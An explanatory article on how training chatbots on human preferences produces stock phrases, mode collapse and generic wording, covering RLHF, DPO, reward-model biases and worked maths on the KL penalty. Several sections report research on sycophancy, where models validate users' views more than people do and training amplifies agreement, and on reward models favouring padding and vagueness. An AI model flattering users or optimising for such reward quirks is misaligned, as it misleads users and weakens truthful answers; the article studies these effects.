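# How training on human preferences makes chatbot phrasing formulaic and generic

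## Stock phrases in chatbot answers and how preference training works

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, each time estimating which piece is likely to come next. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, then train it in several further stages to behave as an assistant. One of those stages uses people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Much of what makes chatbots pleasant to use comes from this stage, but since 2022 researchers and users have suspected that it also makes chatbots repeat themselves and sound alike.

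A user might ask a chatbot a question of taste, such as "Which tea should I drink in the morning?" The first of two invented answers recommends a specific tea.

> I'd choose Assam because it is strong enough to wake you up, it takes milk well, and a decent one costs little. If you find it heavy, Darjeeling might suit you better.

The second does not.

> There are many great options! Black tea has a robust flavour and more caffeine, while green tea is lighter. Herbal teas suit people who avoid caffeine. Ultimately, the best tea is whichever one you enjoy most.

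The second answer ends with a stock closing, a final sentence that appears in many answers and adds little to any of them. With one noun changed, it would fit an answer about sports or novels equally well.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on human preferences. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, with the caveat that no hard evidence supported them, and left the matter "ultimately up to each individual to decide". They chose the question to show that the model goes along with false premises, so the example is evidence that such closings existed, but not of how common they were. They also noticed that the model hedged on simple questions, and suspected this was partly because they had instructed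 the people judging the answers to reward epistemic humility.

### When a phrase counts as a tic

In their critical review *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (version of 1 October 2026), Wu, Li and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". They sort tics into seven categories, each with a question to ask about the context. The tea examples below are invented.

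| Category | How it might look in an answer about tea | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured words | "Let's delve into the intricate world of tea" | Do people use the word this often in similar writing? Does it make a distinction the answer needs? |
| Stock framing | An opening that restates the question, or a closing offer of more help | Does the frame help the reader, or turn up whatever the topic and length? |
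| Rhetorical template | "Tea isn't just a drink, it's a ritual" | Does the contrast move the argument along? |
| Praise and validation | "Great question!" | Is the praise in proportion, and does the answer still examine what the user claimed? |
| Canned empathy | "Mornings can be hard, and that's okay" | Does it respond to anything this user said? |
| Local repetition | The same case for Assam twice in one answer | Does the repeat teach or sum up, or only slow the reader down? |
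| Excessive elaboration | Headings and caveats around a one-word recommendation | How much does the reader learn for the effort? |

The stock closing is best classed as stock framing. Whether it is a tic depends on what the answer needed. A user who worries that drinking green tea at breakfast is bad etiquette may want to hear that the best tea is the one they enjoy. Frequency alone is therefore weak evidence of a tic, since technical writing has to repeat its terms and reassurance can be the right response to a personal disclosure.

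For this reason Wu and colleagues propose measuring both the share of answers in which a pattern occurs and the share in which it occurs and a human annotator judges it unnecessary or inappropriate. In an invented example, 120 of 200 answers to questions of taste end with the stock closing, and annotators find it out of place in 90 of those 120. The first share is then 60% and the second 45%. Wu and colleagues collected no new model responses and found few comparable measurements of the newest models, so their review offers terms for describing tics and a way to count them, but no overall rate.

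### From base model to chatbot

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. A base model given the tea question may answer it, but it may also continue with ten more questions about tea, since web pages often contain lists of questions. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story prompts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

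Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors, called labelers in the paper, wrote the examples, and the SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts. For the tea question, a labeler would write one good answer, and training would make each successive word of it more probable. If many of the examples ended with "whichever one you enjoy most", the model would pick up the habit at this stage, before anyone had compared two answers. According to Lambert, SFT adjusts the model word by word towards a particular text, while training on preferences works on whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid.

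The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to the tea question, and a labeler ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeler between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. If the labeler ranks the noncommittal answer above the one that recommends Assam, the data include both texts and which one ranked higher, but not whether the closing sentence, the friendly tone or the wider choice of teas decided it. Another labeler might well have chosen differently. Labelers on the project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money the team had only one person judge most comparisons.

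People are too slow to judge every answer that training will produce, so the developers train a second model, called a reward model, on their judgments. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The difference between the numbers for two answers represents the log odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other. If the noncommittal answer scores 0.4 higher than the Assam answer, the model predicts that a labeler would choose it about 60 times in 100. These predictions are rough. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models matched about 72% of the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on, and about 70% of other labelers' choices. The reward model can also score answers to questions that no labeler ever saw, such as questions about novels or sports, and whatever it learned from the tea comparisons may carry over.

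In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes an answer to the tea question, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) on about 31,000 prompts, with no human judgments at this stage. This training can lead a chatbot to produce odd text that happens to score well, so they subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the chatbot's word probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. The SFT model is therefore called the reference model. The penalty is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Its weight is written β, and a smaller β lets the chatbot move further from the reference model to raise its score. Labelers preferred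 the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

RLHF is cumbersome. When it uses PPO, four models have to be held in memory at once, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and the chatbot has to write new answers at every step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains the chatbot directly on the stored pairs, making the preferred answer more probable compared with the rejected one than it was under the reference model. In the tea example, the noncommittal answer, including its closing sentence, becomes more probable compared with the Assam answer. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference tuning.

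Preference tuning can produce both useful formatting and verbal tics, according to Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture that accompanies the book. Lambert compares answers from three open models after SFT with answers from the same models after DPO, on 16 shared prompts. The SFT answers tend to be a single block of prose. The DPO answers keep the facts but start with a definition, followed by headers and numbered lists, which Lambert considers easier to use. He also lists "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model" among the marks of early chat models that developers had optimized too hard for a reward.

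Since the 2022 recipe, language models have replaced people in making many of the comparisons, a practice called AI feedback, so the preferences a chatbot learns may themselves come from a chatbot. Preference tuning is also often no longer the last stage. Lambert describes a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematical problem. A program can't check whether Assam is the right tea, so this stage gives no direct signal for or against the stock closing, though it can still shift the model's wording as a side effect.

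### Three ways for answers to be the same

People who complain that chatbots all sound the same may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Most of a model's verbal tics are phrases it repeats across prompts. For example, it may end answers about tea, sports and novels with the same sentence, which a reader notices only after seeing several of the answers.

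A model may also make the same recommendation nearly every time it gets the same prompt. If it were asked the tea question in a hundred separate conversations, it might recommend Assam in 97 of them, and a user who asked only once wouldn't notice the repetition. Repeated recommendations and stock phrases can each occur without the other. A model might recommend six teas equally often and still end every answer with "whichever one you enjoy most".

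Chatbots from different companies can also resemble one another, as when they all recommend Assam. This differs from repetition within a single model, since one model could always recommend Assam while another always recommends sencha. The essayist Gwern Branwen's page *Generative AI mode collapse* claims that ChatGPT's sameness has spread even to models without RLHF, because so many developers use its output to build their own models. The page offers this as an observation, without measurements.

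"Mode collapse" means that a model concentrates its output on one or a few answers where many would be acceptable, but writers often use the term more loosely. *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on an alternative to RLHF, applies it to both a sharp loss of diversity and the repetition of a preferred phrase, and attributes both to optimising strongly for a reward.

### The 2022 post on mode collapse and its correction

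The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse in chatbots owes much to a post that misidentified the training method. In November 2022, a researcher writing as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, based on work done at the AI safety company Conjecture. The post examined text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Asked "are bugs real?", the model gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that the question has no one answer, and it often put the probability of the next word above 99%. It answered "Are AIs real?" with almost the same template. When janus altered sentences mid-reply and let the model continue, it usually came back to the same ending, that it is up to the individual to decide. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it heavily favoured 97, while davinci, an older base model, spread its choices fairly evenly. The post blamed RLHF,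 but janus retracted this later that month in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model. Commenters on the update cited OpenAI's own description of the method as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model-written answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7.

The observations still hold after the correction, but they make the cause harder to identify. A model trained only to imitate selected answers produced a closing almost identical to the one about tea. People had still selected those answers according to their preferences. Some of the answers may also have come from models trained with RLHF, since one commenter relayed a statement from Jan Leike of OpenAI that they came from a mix of previously trained models.

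A later Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated the tests on text-davinci-003, which Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes as a true RLHF model. The fixation on 97 was gone, and over a handful of prompts the base model's choices were no more evenly spread than those of the trained models. Branwen was unconvinced. He reported in the comments that text-davinci-003 was much harder to steer than text-davinci-002 when he asked for Japanese verse, and he argued that a model can have many options for each next word and still end every story at a wedding party. Both sides could be right, because the post measured how predictable a single number was, while Branwen was describing similarities across many poems.

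## What raters and reward models prefer in wording

When a labeler ranks the noncommittal answer about tea above the one that recommends Assam, the data don't include a reason. Researchers have looked for reasons in two ways. The easier way is to count how often a feature, such as a numbered list, appears in the winning and losing answers from a large set of past comparisons. These counts can mislead, because a model that writes better answers may also use more lists. The other way is to edit an answer so that, as far as possible, only one feature changes, and then have people or reward models choose between the versions. The two methods sometimes give opposite results, and people and reward models often choose differently.

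### Familiar wording

Typicality bias is raters' tendency to prefer familiar, probable text when two answers are otherwise equally good. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) expected to find it in preference data because of several older results in psychology. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly (the mere-exposure effect), and they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They also think things are more likely when they come to mind easily, and are less critical of information that fits their beliefs. This research wasn't about chatbots, so it gives a reason to look for the bias but doesn't show that raters of chatbot answers have it.

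As a rough measure of how familiar or conventional an answer is, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used the probability that a base model assigns to it. They assumed that the reward for an answer has three parts:

> reward = usefulness + α × log-probability under the base model + noise

If α is zero, raters don't care how conventional an answer is. If α is positive, raters usually prefer the more conventional of two equally useful answers. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when raters compare two answers to the same prompt.

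They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. It contained 6,874 pairs in which two answers to the same prompt had the same correctness rating. For each answer, they computed the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base. They then fitted a logistic regression that used the difference between the two answers' averages to predict which answer was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49, each with a standard error of 0.05.

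Suppose two answers about tea are equally correct, but the tokens of the noncommittal one are typically twice as probable under Llama. Multiplying the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) by 0.57 gives a difference in log odds of about 0.4, which means raters would find the noncommittal answer more helpful about 60 times in 100. The example is invented, but the gap is realistic, since a difference of one standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs gave the more probable answer about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

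Familiar text had a clear advantage in this dataset, but familiarity itself may not have been the cause, because two equally correct answers can still differ in how well they are written. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, cites evidence that text sampled to be improbable is often incoherent, and that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the probability range. Some of the apparent preference for familiar text could therefore be a preference for well-written text. The regression on the matched pairs also had only one predictor, so it can't separate the effect of probability from those of length or formatting, which may vary with it.

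Zhang, Yu and colleagues repeated the check on four more preference datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each and five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, since they did not match these pairs on correctness and GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the datasets. They also argue that preference tuning sharpens a model's output towards its most typical answers. However, the figure of 0.57 can't be used directly in that argument, because it applies to the average log-probability per token, while their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

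Wataoka and colleagues, cited in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found that language models acting as judges also gave higher scores to text they could easily predict, whoever had written it. In its own comparisons, *A Shared Taste* found that models shared a large preference for model-written text but had no detectable extra preference for their own. Familiar wording may therefore keep its advantage where AI feedback replaces human raters. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* adds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favours predictable writing when judging.

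### Lists, bold text and length

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined 49,865 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. The winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of the winners and 32% of the losers, and bold text appeared in 7.6% of the winners and 4.5% of the losers. Exclamation marks and an affirmative tone were also slightly more common among the winners.

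On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers, the differences in length, bold text and lists were larger. The answers GPT-4 chose averaged 325 words and 43% contained bold text, compared with 239 words and 17% for those it rejected. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 also favours emojis and links while people do not, but in their own counts both were slightly more common in the answers that Arena users chose.

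How developers ask for a judgment may also affect which style is preferred. In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 rated answers separately for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the highest average won. Bold text was only slightly more common in the winning answers, and exclamation marks were slightly less common.

These counts cannot show that users chose answers because of their formatting, since the answers came from different models and differed in many other ways. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website that collects similar votes, warns that an answer's style can bias users and is hard to separate from what they genuinely prefer.

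Zhang, Xiong and colleagues therefore removed a given format from answers that contained it and had GPT-4 Turbo and six open models choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs for each format. A model with no preference would choose the formatted version about half the time. The table gives the percentages for five of the seven models, with ties counted as half a win.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link | Affirmative tone |
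|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 75 | 85 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 58 | 21 |

The models also disagreed widely about an affirmative tone, the tested feature closest to a stock phrase. GPT-4 Turbo chose the affirmative version in 88.75% of pairs, while Zephyr-Beta, a chatbot trained with DPO, favoured it in only 21%. Training could therefore reward or discourage a cheerful opening, depending on which model judges the answers. FsfairX and Zephyr-Beta mostly favoured the formats that were more common among the winning answers in their training data, which explains part of the difference.

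No people judged these edited pairs, so they don't show how far the models' preferences exceed human ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a small check against human judgment. Two annotators, one of them the paper's first author, read 30 pairs in which one version used markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists. They chose the markdown version in 57% of their 60 verdicts. The paper concludes that the markdown preference of most of the model judges it tested is a bias that readers do not share, and makes an exception for GPT-4o. But 60 verdicts are too few to tell whether readers have no preference or a moderate one.

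Strong preferences for a format can come from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues first removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a training set, and the resulting reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list beat the same answer without one. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the training set, or about 100 pairs at most, the share rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. For bold text, adding pairs at the 0.7% level raised the share from 57.5% to 88%. The formatted answer won in every added pair and nothing else differed, so the signal was much clearer than in ordinary ratings. A stock closing might also earn a high score without being common in the data, if it won consistently.

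### Vagueness, length and jargon

Telling people to drink whichever tea they enjoy most is vague advice that commits the chatbot to nothing. The closest evidence on whether such vagueness helps an answer win comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which also tested length, structure, jargon and flattery. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to add the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would be similar on both sides. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three commercial language models judged them. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference.

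GPT-4o had to make an answer vague by turning it into a broad overview of many aspects without details, then make it specific again by going deeper into the most relevant aspect at about the same length. The questions were about language processing research, such as how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions.

The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, much more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. The commercial models also chose vague answers much more often than people did. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, most people preferred an answer with technical details, while the preference model chose one with a summary beginning "In summary, the exploration continues to evolve". That summary could end an answer about almost any field of research if the topic were changed.

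This is good evidence that a reward model can favour generalities that informed readers dislike, but weaker evidence about answers to a question about tea. The three people who judged vagueness were among the paper's authors. They knew the research and had reason to want details, while someone asking about tea may be content with a quick overview. The test also compared entire answers that were vague or specific, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a vague last sentence. In the printed example, the vague answer puts its points under labels such as "Data Utilization", while the specific one is continuous prose. The reward models chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure.

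The results for length help explain the gap between Chatbot Arena and the edited pairs. Arena users tended to vote for longer answers. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to lengthen an answer without changing anything else, people chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1%. The two studies used different raters, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that people like long answers for their content and dislike padding. A reward model that has learned only that longer answers tend to win can't distinguish content from padding.

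Jargon is an example of how a reward model might learn such a shortcut. All four reward models had trained on Skywork, a large collection of comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these and found that when only one answer used jargon, that answer had won 54.4% of the time. Yet when people saw pairs in which jargon was the main difference, they chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time. Skywork's raters may have chosen answers with jargon for other reasons, such as their content. The reward models chose the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, so they penalised it far less than people did.

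For structure, the reward models and people chose the edited version about equally often, so not every reward model preference goes beyond what people want. Each human figure comes from at most 100 pairs, so small differences mean little, but the gaps of about 26 percentage points each for length and jargon are too large to put down to chance.

### Single words

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, readers noticed that chatbots overused certain words, such as "delve", "intricate" and "realm". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether raters' choices caused this. They first compared the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model. Instruct is the Base version after post-training, which included DPO. They gave both versions the first half of each of 9,853 medical abstracts published in 2020, before chatbots were widely available,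 and had them continue the text.

Instruct used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, against 4 for Base. The adjective "nuanced" rose from 0.6 per million to 51, an increase of more than 8,000%. That percentage is so large because the starting number is very small, only one or two occurrences in the whole Base sample. "Radar" also rose by about 2,600%, apparently because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only Instruct wrote about it. Still, Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and all but one of them were also significantly more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

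The comparison between Base and Instruct doesn't show which part of post-training made these words more common, because Instruct has also had supervised fine-tuning, training for tool use and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause overuse and that preference tuning is the most plausible source. But a model can also pick up a word during supervised fine-tuning, by imitating examples that contain it.

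They therefore ran an experiment that imitated a rater's work. Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. Juzek and Ward kept versions of 90 to 110 words and scored each by how many of Instruct's favoured words it contained, giving more weight to words with larger increases. They then chose 30 pairs in which the scores differed most. They recruited 400 participants to resemble the workers who often do this kind of rating. All were from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, about 90% of them in Africa. After excluding nearly half, mostly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 choices.

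Participants chose the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, based on a chi-square test (p < 0.01). That test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them and each pair of texts came up well over 100 times. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and between pairs, also estimated the share at 52.4%. Juzek and Ward report strong significance for this estimate too, but they compared it with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. Their numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, too close to rule out chance.

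The effect also varied by word. When the higher-scoring version in a pair contained "nuanced", participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" seemed to in their earlier study. They had not planned this comparison and say it needs more data.

The experiment did not directly test "delve". Readers had already turned against the word, so Juzek and Ward removed any version that contained it or one of 20 other well-known AI words. Their 2024 study identified those 21 words by combining trends in scientific abstracts with a comparison of human and GPT-3.5 writing. That study also included a small human experiment, but Wu and colleagues conclude that it did not settle the mechanism. Preference tuning remains a plausible source of "delve", but neither study shows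 that raters chose answers because they contained the word.

If raters do prefer such words, Juzek and Ward suggest several possible reasons. Younger people may be more used to words that were already becoming more common before chatbots. Some commentators have proposed that the words are more common in the raters' own varieties of English, but follow-up work has not confirmed this. The task itself may also lead people to prefer these words, if they skim unfamiliar text and take certain words as a sign of quality. In that case, raters anywhere might make the same choices, and hiring a more varied group would do little to change them.

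Juzek and Ward believe that training on a very large number of choices can turn a slight preference into a habit, but they didn't train a model on their participants' choices. Neither did the other studies of raters' preferences described here. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did train chatbots on the scores of biased reward models, but they had created the bias with pairs in which the formatted answer always won. This evidence doesn't show whether a preference of 52 to 48 is enough to produce a verbal tic.

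### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward an answer for agreeing with the person who asked. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues examined preference data and the behaviour of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the work, answers that matched a user's stated view often earned higher preference ratings, and training for those ratings could make models less truthful. This kind of agreement is called sycophancy. It differs from a verbal tic because a model can endorse a false belief in different words each time, but the two overlap when the agreement comes in a stock phrase such as "You're absolutely right".

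Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the flattering tone on its own. They wrote questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and compared answers with and without language that validated the user. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. The commercial language models, when used as judges, chose it in about 75% to 85% of pairs. If developers use such a model to provide AI feedback, that feedback may favor flattering phrases even when human raters would be indifferent to them.

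More recent work has found that people do reward agreement when the model is agreeing with them. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, in a study published in *Science* in 2026 and described by Wu and colleagues. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. Participants who received validating advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more.

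The results may differ because participants in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues read replies to somebody else's opinion, and flattery may lose much of its appeal when it is addressed to another person. Paid raters who compare answers to other people's questions are in a similar position, whereas users who vote on answers to their own questions are the ones being flattered. No study has tested this distinction directly. People also don't welcome every kind of friendliness. Another study that Wu and colleagues cite, by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), found that readers preferred less human-like answers in many settings.

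## How training turns a slight preference into a fixed phrase

Suppose 55 of every 100 raters prefer a tea answer that ends "the best tea is whichever one you enjoy most" to an otherwise identical answer with a different last sentence. A chatbot that reflected their taste exactly would use that closing 55% of the time. But at typical settings, the chatbot that does best in preference tuning uses it at least 88% of the time. This follows from two formulas and school algebra. The worked examples below use invented preferences and assume the chatbot chooses the closing separately from the rest of its answer.

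### From votes to rewards

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards.

> chance that A beats B = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins equals exp(reward of A − reward of B), so the gap between the rewards is the natural logarithm of that ratio.

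> reward of A − reward of B = log(share of raters who prefer A / share who prefer B)

For a 55 to 45 split, the rewards differ by log(55/45), or about 0.20. Only the difference matters, so the second closing can have a reward of 0 and the first a reward of 0.20.

### The trade-off between reward and penalty

RLHF then looks for the chatbot that maximises this quantity:

> average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

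The KL divergence is the log of the ratio between the chatbot's probability for an answer and the reference model's, averaged over the answers the chatbot gives. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

Suppose the reference model uses the two closings equally often and β is 0.1. If the chatbot keeps the 50–50 split, its average reward is 0.100 and there is no penalty. If it always uses the first closing, its reward rises to 0.201. The probability of that closing has doubled, so the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69, and the penalty is 0.069. That leaves 0.131, which is better than an even split. But the best split uses the first closing 88% of the time, with a reward of 0.177, a penalty of 0.033 and a total of 0.144.

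The best probabilities have a simple form for any number of answers.

> best probability of an answer = its reference probability × exp(its reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of reference probability × exp(reward / β) over all possible answers. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

To see why this is the best choice, we can take the log of both sides and solve for the reward, which gives β log(best probability / reference probability) + β log Z. When we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel.

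> objective = β log Z − β × KL divergence from the best probabilities

The first term doesn't depend on the chatbot's probabilities. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the objective is highest when the chatbot's probabilities match the formula exactly. Lambert ends his derivation with the same step, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity.

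### Two closings

Z also cancels when one answer's best probability is divided by another's.

> best odds of A against B = reference odds × exp(reward gap / β)

The reward gap is log(55/45), so exp(reward gap / β) is 55/45 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 the power is 10, which gives odds of about 7.4 to 1, so the chatbot uses the first closing 88% of the time. At β = 0.05 the power is 20, the odds are about 55 to 1, and the share is 98%. At β = 1 the chatbot uses the first closing 55% of the time, which is how often raters prefer it.

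In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove this in general for two answers. If a share p of raters prefer an answer, the training objective is maximized when that answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times p to the power 1/β. They report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of people prefer one answer, and at β = 0.1 the chatbot gives it 99.9999% of the time.

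The table shows how often the best chatbot would use the first closing if the reference model used both equally often.

| Raters who prefer the first closing | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 83% | 99.97% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |

Juzek and Ward estimated a split of about 52 to 48 for overused words, although their data could not rule out chance. If raters do have this preference, training with a weak enough penalty could turn it into a habit. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training would also make a chatbot settle on one of two synonyms when raters have no strong preference between them. Under their formula, this happens only if raters have at least a small preference or the reference model already favours one of the words. Otherwise, the chatbot would keep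 using both equally, however small β is.

How often the reference model already uses a phrase matters as much as the raters' choices. Suppose it uses the preferred closing only 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. At β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by 7.4, and the closing reaches 45% instead of 88%. At β = 0.05, it reaches 86%. A phrase the model rarely writes therefore needs a larger reward or a weaker penalty to become a fixed phrase.

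These figures also assume that rewards stay on the Bradley–Terry scale. Halving every score before reinforcement learning has the same effect as doubling β, so a published β means little without the reward scale.

In practice the reward model scores whole answers. The arithmetic still works for closings if each closing adds a fixed amount to the score and its probability under the reference model doesn't depend on the text before it. Neither condition holds exactly, because a sentence about enjoying your tea fits some answers better than others and may raise the score only after a list of options.

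### A bonus for familiar wording

Typicality bias can narrow the chatbot's choices even when raters think several closings are equally useful, unlike in the first example, where they preferred one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues model this bias by adding α times the log of an answer's reference probability to its reward. In the formula for the best probabilities, this term becomes the reference probability raised to the power α/β. The formula already includes the reference probability once as a factor, so the total power is 1 + α/β.

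> best probability is proportional to (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness / β)

Suppose the reference model has five equally useful closings, which it uses 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10% of the time. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Cubing the shares gives 0.064, 0.008, 0.008, 0.001 and 0.001, which add up to 0.082. Dividing each cube by that total gives the new shares. The most common closing rises from 40% to about 78%, the next two fall to about 10% each, and the last two to about 1% each. If α were zero, all five would keep their original shares. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call the bias a tiebreaker and expect it to matter most in tasks such as writing jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good.

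A power of 3 is only an example. The measured α of 0.57 implies a much smaller power for a single closing, because it applies to the average per token. In a 200-token answer, averaging divides the effect of any one sentence by 200. At β = 0.1, the power for the closing would be only about 1.03, and the most common closing would rise from 40% to about 41%.

The same measured bias could still change the style of the whole answer. In the earlier example, where one answer's tokens were typically twice as probable, the reward gap was about 0.4. At β = 0.1, training would multiply that answer's odds by about 50, on top of the advantage it already had in the reference model. On these numbers, typicality bias is more likely to make an answer conventional throughout than to turn its last sentence into a fixed phrase.

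The derivation also uses the same model to measure how familiar an answer is and to calculate the KL penalty. In practice, the penalty usually measures divergence from the model after supervised fine-tuning, which may have different habits from the base model. If fine-tuning taught the model a closing that is rare in ordinary text, typicality bias would work against that closing.

### Agreement with the user

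Sycophancy can grow in the same way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) point out that many earlier tests showed where models agree too readily, but not why. They explain it by the way preference optimisation amplifies what the reward favours.

Suppose a reward model scores an answer 0.1 higher if it endorses the user's opinion, and the reference model endorses it 20% of the time. At β = 0.05, the formula for two closings multiplies the odds of an endorsement by exp(2), or about 7.4, so the trained chatbot endorses the opinion about 65% of the time. A reward gap of 0.1 corresponds to raters choosing the agreeable answer 52.5% of the time, a preference that would be hard to notice in a small sample. If the reward model scored agreement 0.1 lower instead, training would make endorsements rarer.

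### What to blame

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty, the pursuit of reward or the raters' preferences cause the narrowing.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, blame the KL penalty. They want a chatbot's answers to match the proportions of people's preferences, so if 51% of people prefer one answer to another, the chatbot should give it 51% of the time. Without a penalty, the chatbot that earns the most reward always gives the majority's answer. A KL penalty prevents this, but it also carries over the reference model's tendencies. In the tea example, suppose the reference model uses the first closing 90% of the time. Even with a perfect reward model and β = 1, the chatbot that scores best under the penalty would use that closing about 92% of the time, although only 55% of raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues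 use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear from the chatbot's answers.

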